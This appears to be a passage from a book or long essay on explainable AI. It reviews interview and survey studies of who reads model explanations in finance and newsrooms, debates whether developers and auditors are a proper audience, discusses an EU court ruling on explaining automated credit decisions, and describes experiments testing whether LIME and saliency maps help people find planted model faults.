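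## Interviews and surveys on who uses explanations at work

The students in the eye-test experiment wrote for nurses and patients because the assignment told them to. At work, somebody first has to decide whether anyone outside the development team will get an explanation. Several groups of researchers have asked people at companies, banks and news organisations about this. Their results give more direct evidence on whether XAI serves the wrong audience than counts of user studies and citations do.

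### Eight uses in 2020

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about 50 people from about 30 organisations for what they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanation methods. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described what their organisations did with explanations and who read them.

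In this second group, machine learning engineers were the most common readers, followed by experts in the subject, such as loan officers. The paper lists eight uses:

| What the model did | Who read the explanation | How the organisation judged the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Assessed insurance risk | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Content moderators | Completeness |
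| Distributed cash | Engineers | Sensitivity to small changes in the input |
| Detected smiles | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Classified posts as positive or negative | Engineers | Size of the change that alters the output |
| Helped with access to Medicare | Engineers | Size of the change that alters the output |
| Detected objects in images | Engineers | Size of the change that alters the output |

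Engineers received five of the eight explanations, and subject experts received the other three. None went to a borrower, a driver or an applicant for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people.

All the criteria in the last column are computed scores. Completeness, for example, means that the attributions add up to the model's output. The loan officers' explanations could pass that check even if no loan officer understood them.

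The gap between engineers and other users is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Bhatt and colleagues write that engineers and data scientists "overwhelmingly" consumed the explanations, but these groups used five of the eight described, a modest majority. Those eight are a selection, and the paper gives no count for all the organisations. The paper lists loan officers and content moderators as experts, but they are also end users because they act on a model's output. Engineers checking the object detector saw how much, on average over many images, someone would have to alter an image to get it past the filter. This is a doubtful example of an explanation because it measures the model's robustness and explains little about any one decision. It is clearer that the people affected by the decisions received none of the eight explanations.

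### Why customers didn't see them

Several of these organisations had wanted to explain decisions to the public. One insurer hoped to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The computation was too slow, and when the insurer ran it anyway, it often picked the same few unusual drivers for every customer. Another organisation wanted to use a counterfactual method to tell Medicare applicants how to correct errors in their forms. Meanwhile, its engineers could use the same method to compare models.

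One company explained credit models for lenders, whose customer support staff could use its SHAP-style attributions to tell applicants what had counted in a decision, for example that 55% of it came down to their age. The company did not show the explanations to applicants directly, but hoped to do so eventually.

Bhatt and colleagues report four main reasons why organisations held explanations back:

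- The explanations could expose spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the data that don't reflect real causes.
- Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited.
- Explanations could leak information about the model or the people in its training data, a concern that three organisations raised.
- Organisations had no clear way to decide what they wanted an explanation for.

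Only the last of these clearly fits the 2017 accusation. An explanation that exposes a spurious correlation has worked as intended. One company's software for detecting raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile, and the company's engineers needed to know that. A company that hides such a finding from customers may be protecting its reputation, but that isn't a fault in the method. Privacy is also a separate problem, since even an explanation based on excellent psychology could reveal somebody's data.

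Slow computation does less to excuse the researchers, because developers can tolerate it more easily than other people can. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that one interviewee described starting a job in the evening and collecting the results the next morning, while another said that staff would abandon a tool that took an hour. Researchers who pictured an applicant waiting at a screen would have had more reason to make their methods fast.

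### Checking models at banks

Banks have another group of potential readers, the staff who check models they didn't build. The data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' first group said that internal risk and legal teams had to review every machine learning model in finance before deployment. They hoped explanations would help judge whether a model's reasoning was sound, but these teams did not yet use explanation tools. At the lenders that used the credit company's attributions, however, risk analysts did review the attributions before launch, to see whether the model relied on the same features a person would.

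The data scientists' audits followed US guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7. Regulators replaced it in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as practical ways to check a model's design, which it calls validation. Internal audit separately checks that the bank's procedures for managing its models are rigorous. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following it, so it gives banks a reason to use explanations but doesn't oblige them to.

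Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, and some of them also talked about regulators. One said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without it would not get approval. Another interviewee, who worked under looser regulation, said that regulators there didn't really ask how the model worked. Evite and colleagues recruited mostly in Europe, where the rules are stricter, so they may have heard more about regulators than they would have elsewhere.

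In one example from the same interviews, a data science team showed SHAP plots to the business staff at a bank, who couldn't follow them. The staff were used to regression coefficients, which give the change in the output when an input rises by one unit, but SHAP values mean something else. One of the team eventually sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect. Someone at another organisation had a language model rewrite SHAP values in plainer words, but a third interviewee warned that such text may have little to do with the input and needs constant checking.

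One interviewee described a system that gave different readers different amounts of detail. The customer would see something like "no, because your balance is too low", and developers or auditors could trace the decision back through more technical steps. This at least shows that organisations can explain a decision to more than one audience.

A larger survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), confirms that explanation methods are common in finance. It received responses from 118 firms, and 81% of those using AI also used some explanation method, with SHAP among the most popular at 64%. But the published results on explainability cover which methods firms used, not who read the output, so they don't show whether anyone outside the data science team read it.

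### What later studies found

Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose count of user studies at machine learning conferences came up earlier, also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations. They asked about a recent project and allowed several answers to most questions:

| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the explanations for? | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
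| | Experts in other fields | 50.0% |
| | Non-experts | 29.4% |
| What were they meant to achieve? | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| | Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging or improving the model | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |

Debugging was therefore a common aim but not the dominant one. Half the respondents wrote for experts in fields other than machine learning. The figure for compliance is lower than the bank interviews would suggest, probably because 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, and few academics need a regulator's approval for a research project.

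The survey also found that 44.1% of respondents thought it was challenging "to understand or explain" the results to end users. Some of them may have meant that they couldn't understand the results themselves. If most of them meant explaining, the finding matches the complaint about SHAP plots at the bank. Only 11.8% of respondents had used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct.

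Trust was an even more prominent aim among specialists in language processing. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them, about two-thirds from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's output and win the trust of users or clients. Fewer mentioned debugging, but the number is unclear. The paper's table of motives lists four people, while the text gives three others as examples. If both are right, nearly half of the interviewees mentioned it.

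An explanation meant to win trust has an audience outside the development team but may not serve it. One data scientist said the purpose was to reassure clients and remove obstacles to adopting AI. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know when it is wrong, and an explanation designed to reassure may make errors harder to notice. Trust can be a good aim if the model is trustworthy, and the interviewees named faithfulness as one of the main qualities of a useful explanation.

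Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. About three-quarters of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, which doesn't necessarily conflict, since a method can help and still fall short. Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees reported that an explanation they found meaningful was unclear to clients or project partners, so they knew about the problem that Cooper thought programmers overlook.

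### Newsrooms without the tools

News organisations are an exception to the pattern of explanations for engineers. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine of them, including the BBC, the Los Angeles Times and Der Spiegel, for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*. Seven personalise at least part of what readers see, and another had recently dropped personalisation after six months. None of the nine explicitly reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose.

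When a recommendation looked wrong, engineers mostly investigated by hand. They might check what the model had suggested to a few users, or compare one user's reading history with those of similar users. When asked about explainable AI, many thought first of messages for readers, like Netflix's reasons for suggesting a film, and not of a tool for their own work. One interviewee did say it would be great to know of a method that could catch everything that might go wrong. The engineers' most common complaints were about data and infrastructure, which a saliency map or SHAP plot wouldn't fix.

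Three organisations had dashboards that helped technical staff discuss recommendations with editors. At one, editors could spot unsuitable pairings of articles. When the system linked a report about arson at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, they objected that this might be inappropriate. Someone at another organisation said they tried to show editors how the model worked, including "the feature significance". That sounds a lot like feature attribution, so the finding that nobody used such methods may be slightly too strong. The same person thought the engineers "probably use everything" for debugging but wasn't certain.

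Few organisations offered readers much explanation, and some interviewees doubted that readers wanted any. One recalled that only one person, a student interested in the subject, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others worried about complaints or clutter, or had more urgent work. The lack of questions is weak evidence that readers don't want explanations, because they may not know that an algorithm chose their articles or whom to ask about it. Still, a strange article suggestion does much less harm than a refused loan, so failing to explain it is easier to excuse.

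Kareem and colleagues conclude that explainability tools mainly support internal debugging, and say that this echoes Bhatt and colleagues. Their own interviews don't support this conclusion, because the debugging they describe was manual. Explanations seldom reached the public in either study. Engineers were the main readers in Bhatt and colleagues' 2020 study, but those in the newsrooms Kareem and colleagues studied mostly worked without explanations, and the clearest examples of internal explanation there were for editors.

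### Who answered the questions

The contrast may come partly from how the researchers recruited participants. Dhaini and colleagues looked for people with experience of explaining language models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who had used XAI, so everyone they reached was bound to have some use for explanations. Kareem and colleagues recruited people because they worked on news recommendations, so they could find organisations that used no explanation methods. The first two studies can describe what XAI users want from it, but they can't show how many developers use it.

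All these samples are small, and most of the people in them volunteered or came through personal contacts. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found their fifteenth interviewee through a referral. Two other teams, Evite and colleagues and Kareem and colleagues, started from their own networks and asked interviewees to suggest others. Moshkovitz and colleagues had 34 respondents, 52.9% of whom aimed at debugging. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 70%.

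Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led Bhatt and colleagues' interviews with the 20 data scientists. The interviewers asked them, among other things, whether explainability would help with their difficulties, which is a leading question. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. Its members probably care more about openness than the average company. That makes the lack of explanations for the public more striking, because other companies were presumably no better.

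The second group consisted of executives, scientists, engineers and professors. They would know whether their organisation had released an explanation to customers, but they were poorly placed to report whether loan officers read the explanations they received. The later studies also included hardly any affected people. So the interviews record what technical and professional staff said they did with explanations, not whether the explanations helped anyone, including the developers.

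### First choice or last resort

If XAI was supposed to help loan applicants, the fact that its main products went to developers instead supports the charge. But developers also wanted explanations, which counts against it. Most of the data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' first group struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would narrow down the cause. They had this need before they had the tools, although a seller of such tools asked the questions.

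It matters whether organisations chose developers as the audience or were left with them after other plans failed. Both happened among the six organisations that Bhatt and colleagues describe in some detail. Two content moderation teams used the methods to test their own filters and did not intend the explanations for the public. The insurer, the credit company and the Medicare project all hoped to reach customers or applicants. The company with the smile detector had not managed to offer drivers any of the techniques it wanted to use, but its engineers found them useful for reviewing the model's mistakes. These last four organisations seem to have wanted a wider audience than the developers and other staff they ended up with.

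The 2026 survey gives more support to the view that developers were an intended audience, because 61.8% of respondents named machine learning researchers and practitioners when asked directly whom they intended the explanations for. But the survey had no question about who eventually read the explanations, so it can't show how many projects set out to help a doctor and ended up helping only the person who built the model.

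None of this shows what the researchers who invented the methods intended. Organisations choose from what researchers publish, and developers often do the choosing. In the survey, 52.9% of respondents picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 23.5% because its interface suited the end user. Cooper thought programmers simplified their own job at the user's expense. Developers who choose explanation methods this way may be doing the same, and could keep doing so even if researchers offered methods that applicants understood.

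## The argument that developers and auditors are a proper audience

When interviewers found that developers were often the main readers of AI explanations, critics could take this as a sign that XAI had missed its audience. It is only a failure, though, if developers are the wrong readers. The main reply to the 2017 accusation is that they aren't. Different writers have supplied parts of this reply, and together they make the following argument:

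- An explanation is good or bad only for a particular person with a particular purpose.
- Developers and auditors have purposes that matter.
- Technical explanations, such as feature attributions and saliency maps, suit those purposes.
- Researchers who build technical explanations for developers and auditors have therefore done nothing wrong.

### Good for whom

Hardly anyone disputes that the value of an explanation depends on its reader. Tomsett and colleagues argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is. They define interpretability as the extent to which someone gains information from the system and can use it. A table of log-odds can therefore be very interpretable to the lender's developer but hardly interpretable to the applicant. Martens and colleagues repeat the slogan about inmates, but they also say that a good explanation depends on the recipient,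 the goal and the circumstances. Miller and colleagues could not easily object either, given the passage from Hilton that opens their paper.

However, an explanation that serves one person's purpose can work against someone else's. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant may want to know how to get a better risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Martens and colleagues add that a counterfactual such as "if your income were higher than $3,000" reveals the bank's threshold. A researcher who builds explanations only for the lender's staff may be taking the lender's side without having thought about it.

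### An old division

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, which imitated the reasoning of specialists in fields such as medicine and geology. According to Preece and colleagues, people soon realised that these systems needed explanations so that developers could test them and end users could trust them. If so, developers have been an audience for about as long as AI systems have had explanations.

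In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) give developers an even stronger claim to be a proper audience. They write that explainability grew out of the professional need to find out how a system works, fix it and improve it, and that the field turned to end users later. This doesn't quite fit Preece and colleagues' history, in which developers and end users were both there early on. But in both versions developers were an early audience, not one that XAI settled for after failing everyone else.

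Expert systems also drew an early form of the complaint. These programs printed a trace of their reasoning because that was fairly easy to make them do. End users found the traces largely unintelligible, because specialists in the subject didn't recognise the reasoning as similar to their own. Developers often found them hard to interpret too. Engineers later reorganised some systems so that the explanations would make sense to specialists, but by then the boom was effectively over and few people took up the idea.

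Developers still want explanations mainly for testing and debugging. Tomsett and colleagues describe some auditors as safety testers, who examine what a system might do before anyone uses it, and others as investigators, who examine what it has already done. Some auditors also recommend changes, such as retraining a model to ignore a sensitive attribute.

These purposes matter to people who never see the explanation. If a developer notices from an attribution table that somebody has recorded monthly salaries as yearly ones, and corrects the records, the affected applicants get fairer decisions. A tool that serves developers can therefore also help applicants, provided it reveals such faults and the lender fixes them.

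### Models for experts who know the limits

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), three critics of XAI, make the best argument that technical explanations suit technical readers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* compares methods such as LIME to scientific models. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering but not for GPS satellites, whose designers must allow for general relativity. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics because they know where it stops working. Similarly, LIME's simple formula may describe a credit model well for applicants similar to the one whose result is being explained, and badly for everyone else. An expert who knows this can use the formula to estimate how the result would change if that applicant's data were slightly different.

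Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such approximations can be "extremely useful" to experts, for instance in debugging. They call their usefulness to non-experts, including the people a system makes decisions about, "highly questionable". They sympathize with the 2017 complaint and even overstate its count, writing that none of the listed papers used social science research on explanation when at least five did. So they had no obvious motive to concede that experts benefit.

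Their concession only covers experts who know the limits of the approximation, and those limits are easy to miss. The scores in the loan table depended on which applicants the developer chose for comparison, and images raise the same problem. If the method compares each part of a picture with plain grey, grey areas will seem to have no effect, and if it uses a blurred copy instead, the model will seem to ignore colour and respond only to fine texture. A developer who chose the comparison can allow for this, but one who installed a package and kept the default settings may not know there was a choice. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that XAI researchers generally avoid testing their approximations or stating where they hold. If that is right, many developers are using a scientific model without being told when it fails.

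Writers who match methods to readers also disagree. Tomsett and colleagues suggest LIME for operators, who in the loan example are the lender's customer-facing staff. Preece and colleagues say that developers use LIME and SHAP, but also that developers tend to focus on techniques tied to a model's inner workings, while users value post-hoc ones. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) assigns LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, people who act on a model's output and people it affects. All three papers base their matches on reasoning about what each group needs, not on experiments. They don't establish that attributions suit developers best, though that is plausible.

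Saliency maps are a clearer case. Preece and colleagues think they have immediate value for developers, although many of the methods are unstable or unreliable. Users may trust a system less after seeing a saliency map, because the highlighted pixels can make the system look alien. But a developer would want to know if a model relied on strange pixels, so the map may be useful for testing for the same reason it puts users off.

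### Auditors are a harder case

People who make this argument tend to group developers and auditors together, but auditors often know less about machine learning. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises the habit of using people's jobs to infer what they need, because this confuses needs with expertise. An auditor might want the same detail about individual features as a developer but be less able to understand it. Dhar and colleagues rate auditors' technical knowledge as only medium, and Mittelstadt and colleagues count regulators among the "non-insiders" that XAI should help.

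Auditors also need explanations to be reproducible, which developers can often do without. Tomsett and colleagues say that if an auditor regenerates the explanation for an old decision, it should be identical to the one given at the time. But Martens and colleagues warn that approximate SHAP, run twice on the same case with different random seeds, can produce two different sets of important features. A developer looking for bugs can run it ten times and see which features keep coming up, but an auditor investigating a refusal from last March needs the explanation the lender had then. The lender can solve this by storing every explanation, or the seed and the exact version of the model, but it has to plan for this beforehand.

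So the reply is stronger for developers than for auditors, at least on format. Auditors are just as legitimate an audience, but researchers can't assume that what suits developers will also suit auditors.

### Papers that promise something else

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose that the evaluation of a method should match the contribution its authors claim. By this principle, it is unfair to criticise a debugging method because patients can't read its output, but a method's usefulness to developers doesn't justify a claim that it helps patients. The defence therefore can't cover the many XAI papers that claim to serve users, except where "users" means developers.

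In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make this objection about the field as a whole. DARPA, the US military research agency whose 2016 programme did much to establish XAI, named end users as the target audience and their trust as the aim. But according to the paper, the methods have mostly helped developers with debugging.

Not every researcher shared DARPA's goal, however. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that some projects were aimed at developers and others at regulators, but they adopt DARPA's goal as the starting point for their analysis. Anyone who assumes that XAI is for end users will naturally classify debugging as a side effect. Afroogh and colleagues also include regulators and compliance officers among the end users whose trust XAI was supposed to calibrate, so by their definition some auditors were always part of the target audience.

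A different objection is that researchers are not developers. Preece and colleagues distinguish developers, who build applications, from theorists, who want to advance the understanding of AI, though many people are both. A theorist may want to know how neural networks represent shapes in general, while a developer may need to find out by the end of the week why one model rejects self-employed applicants. A researcher who builds explanations for people like herself could easily fail the developer too. The charge that researchers build "for ourselves" would then be true, and pointing out that developers are a proper audience would not answer it.

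The survey of 34 people by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. Those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 26.5% had trouble with unclear parameter choices. Most of them worked at universities, and developers at companies probably have less time to work these things out. Researchers seem to have given practitioners many methods and little guidance on choosing between them.

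Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. They count model developers as stakeholders, so the exemption covers a good deal of mechanistic interpretability but not debugging tools. It probably covers a minority of papers. They used a language model to review 617 conference papers, and it classified 76% as demonstrating or discussing a concrete downstream impact of explainability. Some of those may still have been mainly scientific and mentioned an application only in passing.

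### What the reply leaves standing

A paper that names developers as its audience still has to show that its method helps them, because developers can misread a chart too. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people in a few circumstances, such as when a method is immature, but having a technical audience isn't one of them. For a tool meant to reveal errors, they would measure whether people identify errors better with it. Pointing to developers as the audience therefore answers the claim that researchers served the wrong audience, but not the claim that they failed to test on people.

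The argument also justifies only individual papers, whereas Miller and his co-authors complained about "most of us". A medical researcher who works on mice does nothing wrong, but if all medical researchers worked on mice, patients would have grounds for complaint. Similarly, every XAI paper written for developers could be justified, and loan applicants could still have no explanations they can use. Preece and colleagues observe that users generally don't contribute to the research literature, so they are badly placed to correct an imbalance. The counts of papers don't show how large the imbalance is.

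Researchers could build explanations that several groups can use. Preece and colleagues propose a layered explanation, with an example from wildlife monitoring. The first layer shows which pixels led the system to label a picture "gorilla". The next connects those pixels to recognisable features of a gorilla. The last gives examples showing that the system doesn't mislabel pictures of humans. Developers would mainly want the pixels, and people worried about discrimination would mainly want the examples. This is only a proposal, but it suggests that researchers don't always have to choose between audiences.

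### Critics who keep the technical part

In a 2023 paper, Miller points out that a doctor using an AI system makes two judgements, one about the patient and one about the system. The doctor mainly wants to know which disease explains the symptoms, but XAI explains why the system gave its diagnosis. Miller takes this mismatch as a reason to redesign tools for doctors. His argument also supports the developer's side, because developers do want to know why the system gave its output.

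Miller also scores standard XAI on six criteria for supporting decisions. It fails to help people find options or weigh what matters to those affected, and it gets partial marks for possibilities, judgement and trade-offs. It gets full marks only for making the tool understandable, which Miller considers important for finding mistakes. He says in one sentence that XAI has uses beyond decision support, including verification, regulation and scientific discovery, but offers no evidence that the methods work well there. Still, his 2023 complaint is compatible with treating developers and auditors as a proper audience.

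Afroogh and colleagues want to abandon post-hoc explanations for end users, but they too would keep technical analysis of models, as long as it is faithful. End users would instead get systems that experts had tested and certified. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although nobody completely understands how it works. They say that XAI has largely benefited developers, then shortly afterwards that it currently serves neither developers nor auditors well. Both could be true if developers benefited the most but still not much.

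Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a right to an explanation may sometimes do end users more harm than good. In law, having to give reasons makes a human decision-maker more careful. An explanation computed after a refusal can't have this effect on the model, because the model has already produced its output. But it can be very effective at making the decision seem legitimate, and so persuade people to accept decisions they should have challenged.

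This is a serious objection to explanations designed to reassure, but a less convincing reason to give applicants no explanation, because the people who run the model can still respond to pressure. A lender that must explain every refusal may choose its model more carefully. Certification also leaves a gap, because an applicant can learn from a certificate that the model is accurate on average, but not why she was refused.

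### What an affected person must be told

European Union law now limits how far a company can rely on the argument that its explanations are for experts. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

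An Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the same rule for the six months before and after hers, which an auditor would find very useful.

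The Court of Justice held instead that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to express their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it.

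This applies the reply's own principle, that the quality of an explanation depends on who is using it and for what purpose, to a reader the reply leaves out. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an explanation that is easy to read but misdescribes the model, so a lender can't meet the standard just by having a chatbot write something friendly.

Technical readers still have a role. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Someone there may well need the formula, which the judgment rejects only as an explanation for the customer.

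The ruling covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect, so it may not apply to a lender whose loan officers genuinely decide. It also binds the organisations that use people's data, not the researchers who invent explanation methods, so publishing a method that only developers can read does not break the law.

### The refused loan again

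The invented loan refusal shows how much depends on the reader and the aim:

| Explanation | Reader | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP table | Developer | Find errors in the data or model | Suitable, if the developer knows what the baseline is |
| SHAP table | Loan officer | Decide whether to accept the refusal | Doubtful, because it omits facts the model never had |
| SHAP table | Applicant | Understand and contest the refusal | At fault, because log-odds mean nothing to most applicants |
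| SHAP table | Auditor | Check for discrimination | Not enough, because it covers only one case |
| Counterfactual about income | Applicant | Learn what would have changed the result | Suitable, if it is true and also lists the data used |
| Counterfactual about income | Developer | Find errors in the data or model | Weak, because it gives only one point at which the decision changes |

Log-odds are convenient for the developer because the baseline and the feature contributions add up exactly to the total, but they are the credit applicant's main obstacle to understanding the explanation. Martens and colleagues use a SHAP explanation sent to a lay person after a credit refusal as their example of an incoherent explanation.

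The counterfactual suits the applicant much better, and the Court of Justice accepted that this kind of explanation could be enough. But the court also said that affected people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. "With an income of £33,000 you would have got the loan" leaves out job tenure and the age of the account, so the lender would be safer adding a sentence that mentions them.

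Miller and his critics could probably accept every row of the table. They would disagree about which rows describe most XAI research, and about who is to blame when an explanation reaches the wrong reader. If a researcher offers SHAP as a debugging aid and a lender sends its output to an applicant, the lender is at fault. But the researcher shares the blame if they promised that SHAP would help applicants understand decisions, even if developers like it.

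If researchers answered the accusation by changing "users" to "developers" in the introduction, they would be claiming that the table helps developers find errors, and they would need evidence for that too.

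## Tests of whether explanations help find faults

Researchers can test whether explanations help developers by building a model with a known fault, giving people the model and its explanations, and counting how many find the fault. In a 2026 survey, about half of the respondents said they used explanations for debugging, but we can't tell from that whether the explanations worked.

Most of the tests concern spurious correlations. A model that relies on one can score very well until it is used on data without that pattern. Before then, accuracy figures don't reveal the problem, but an explanation might.

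### Snow, message headers and a source tag

The best-known success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the photograph. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but a husky in snow was labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow was labelled a husky. The students answered some questions, then answered them again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

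| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. Some students might have thought of the snow anyway, since the first round of questions had asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, and both of its mistakes were clues to that.

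A comparison with sham explanations would have been even better. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words LIME picked raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

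Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a fault that they hadn't planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of posts it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning then read the explanations and marked words for removal. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on web pages from other sources.

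An improvement on new data is better evidence than a change in trust. But the workers were told to pick out words that didn't belong, so they already knew what kind of fault to look for. They were also lay people, so the result is odd to cite in defence of explanations that only developers can read.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had suspected. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. Saliency maps for one of them, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. The older classifier could no longer recognise the horse after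 the researchers cut the tag out, and it changed its classification of a Ferrari from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto the picture.

Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags, so they had clearly learned something new from the saliency maps. But the same team missed another fault when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that somebody had added to the edges of the pictures to make them square. The team found this only with SpRAy, a program they had written to group similar saliency maps so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

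Several members of the team had invented the method that produced the maps, so they were unusually good at reading them. Successes like this are also more likely to be published than cases where the maps revealed nothing.

### Saliency maps for a scrambled network

A saliency map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this. The first scrambles the network:

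1. Compute a saliency map for an image, using the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until nothing remains of what the network learned.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt", and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess when it sees new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method isn't showing how the images relate to their labels.

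Two methods passed both tests, GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. A developer who used them on a broken network would still see a neat outline of the bird in the photograph and might conclude that the network was working.

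Some other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird survived the scrambling, but the signs became meaningless, so pixels that had counted for the answer might now count against it. A numerical comparison revealed this, but a person looking at the maps could easily have missed it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images in the test. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. A good map should highlight the object that the network had to name. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, and the paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient over it. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a warning about a method rather than proof that it is useless.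 Both papers also used proxy evaluations, so passing either kind of test doesn't show that a method would help a developer find a fault.

### Testers who judged the dog breeds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put the question to people. They asked 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising animals. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model had predicted, and a saliency map for each photograph. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some of the models were sound and others had one of four faults:

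- The model had learned to rely on the background.
- Some of its training images had the wrong labels.
- Its top layer had lost its learned parameters.
- The photographs showed breeds that it had never seen in training.

Participants firmly rejected models with any of the last three faults, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which anyone who knows dogs can see without a map. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on the maps when they can't judge the answers themselves. Computed tests suggest that the maps wouldn't have helped with wrong labels, because a training image produced much the same map whether its label was right or wrong.

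For the background fault, the maps did highlight the background. With two of the three saliency methods, the faulty model's median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With the third, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. According to the abstract, people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too harsh for this fault, although opinions varied widely and some participants still recommended the model.

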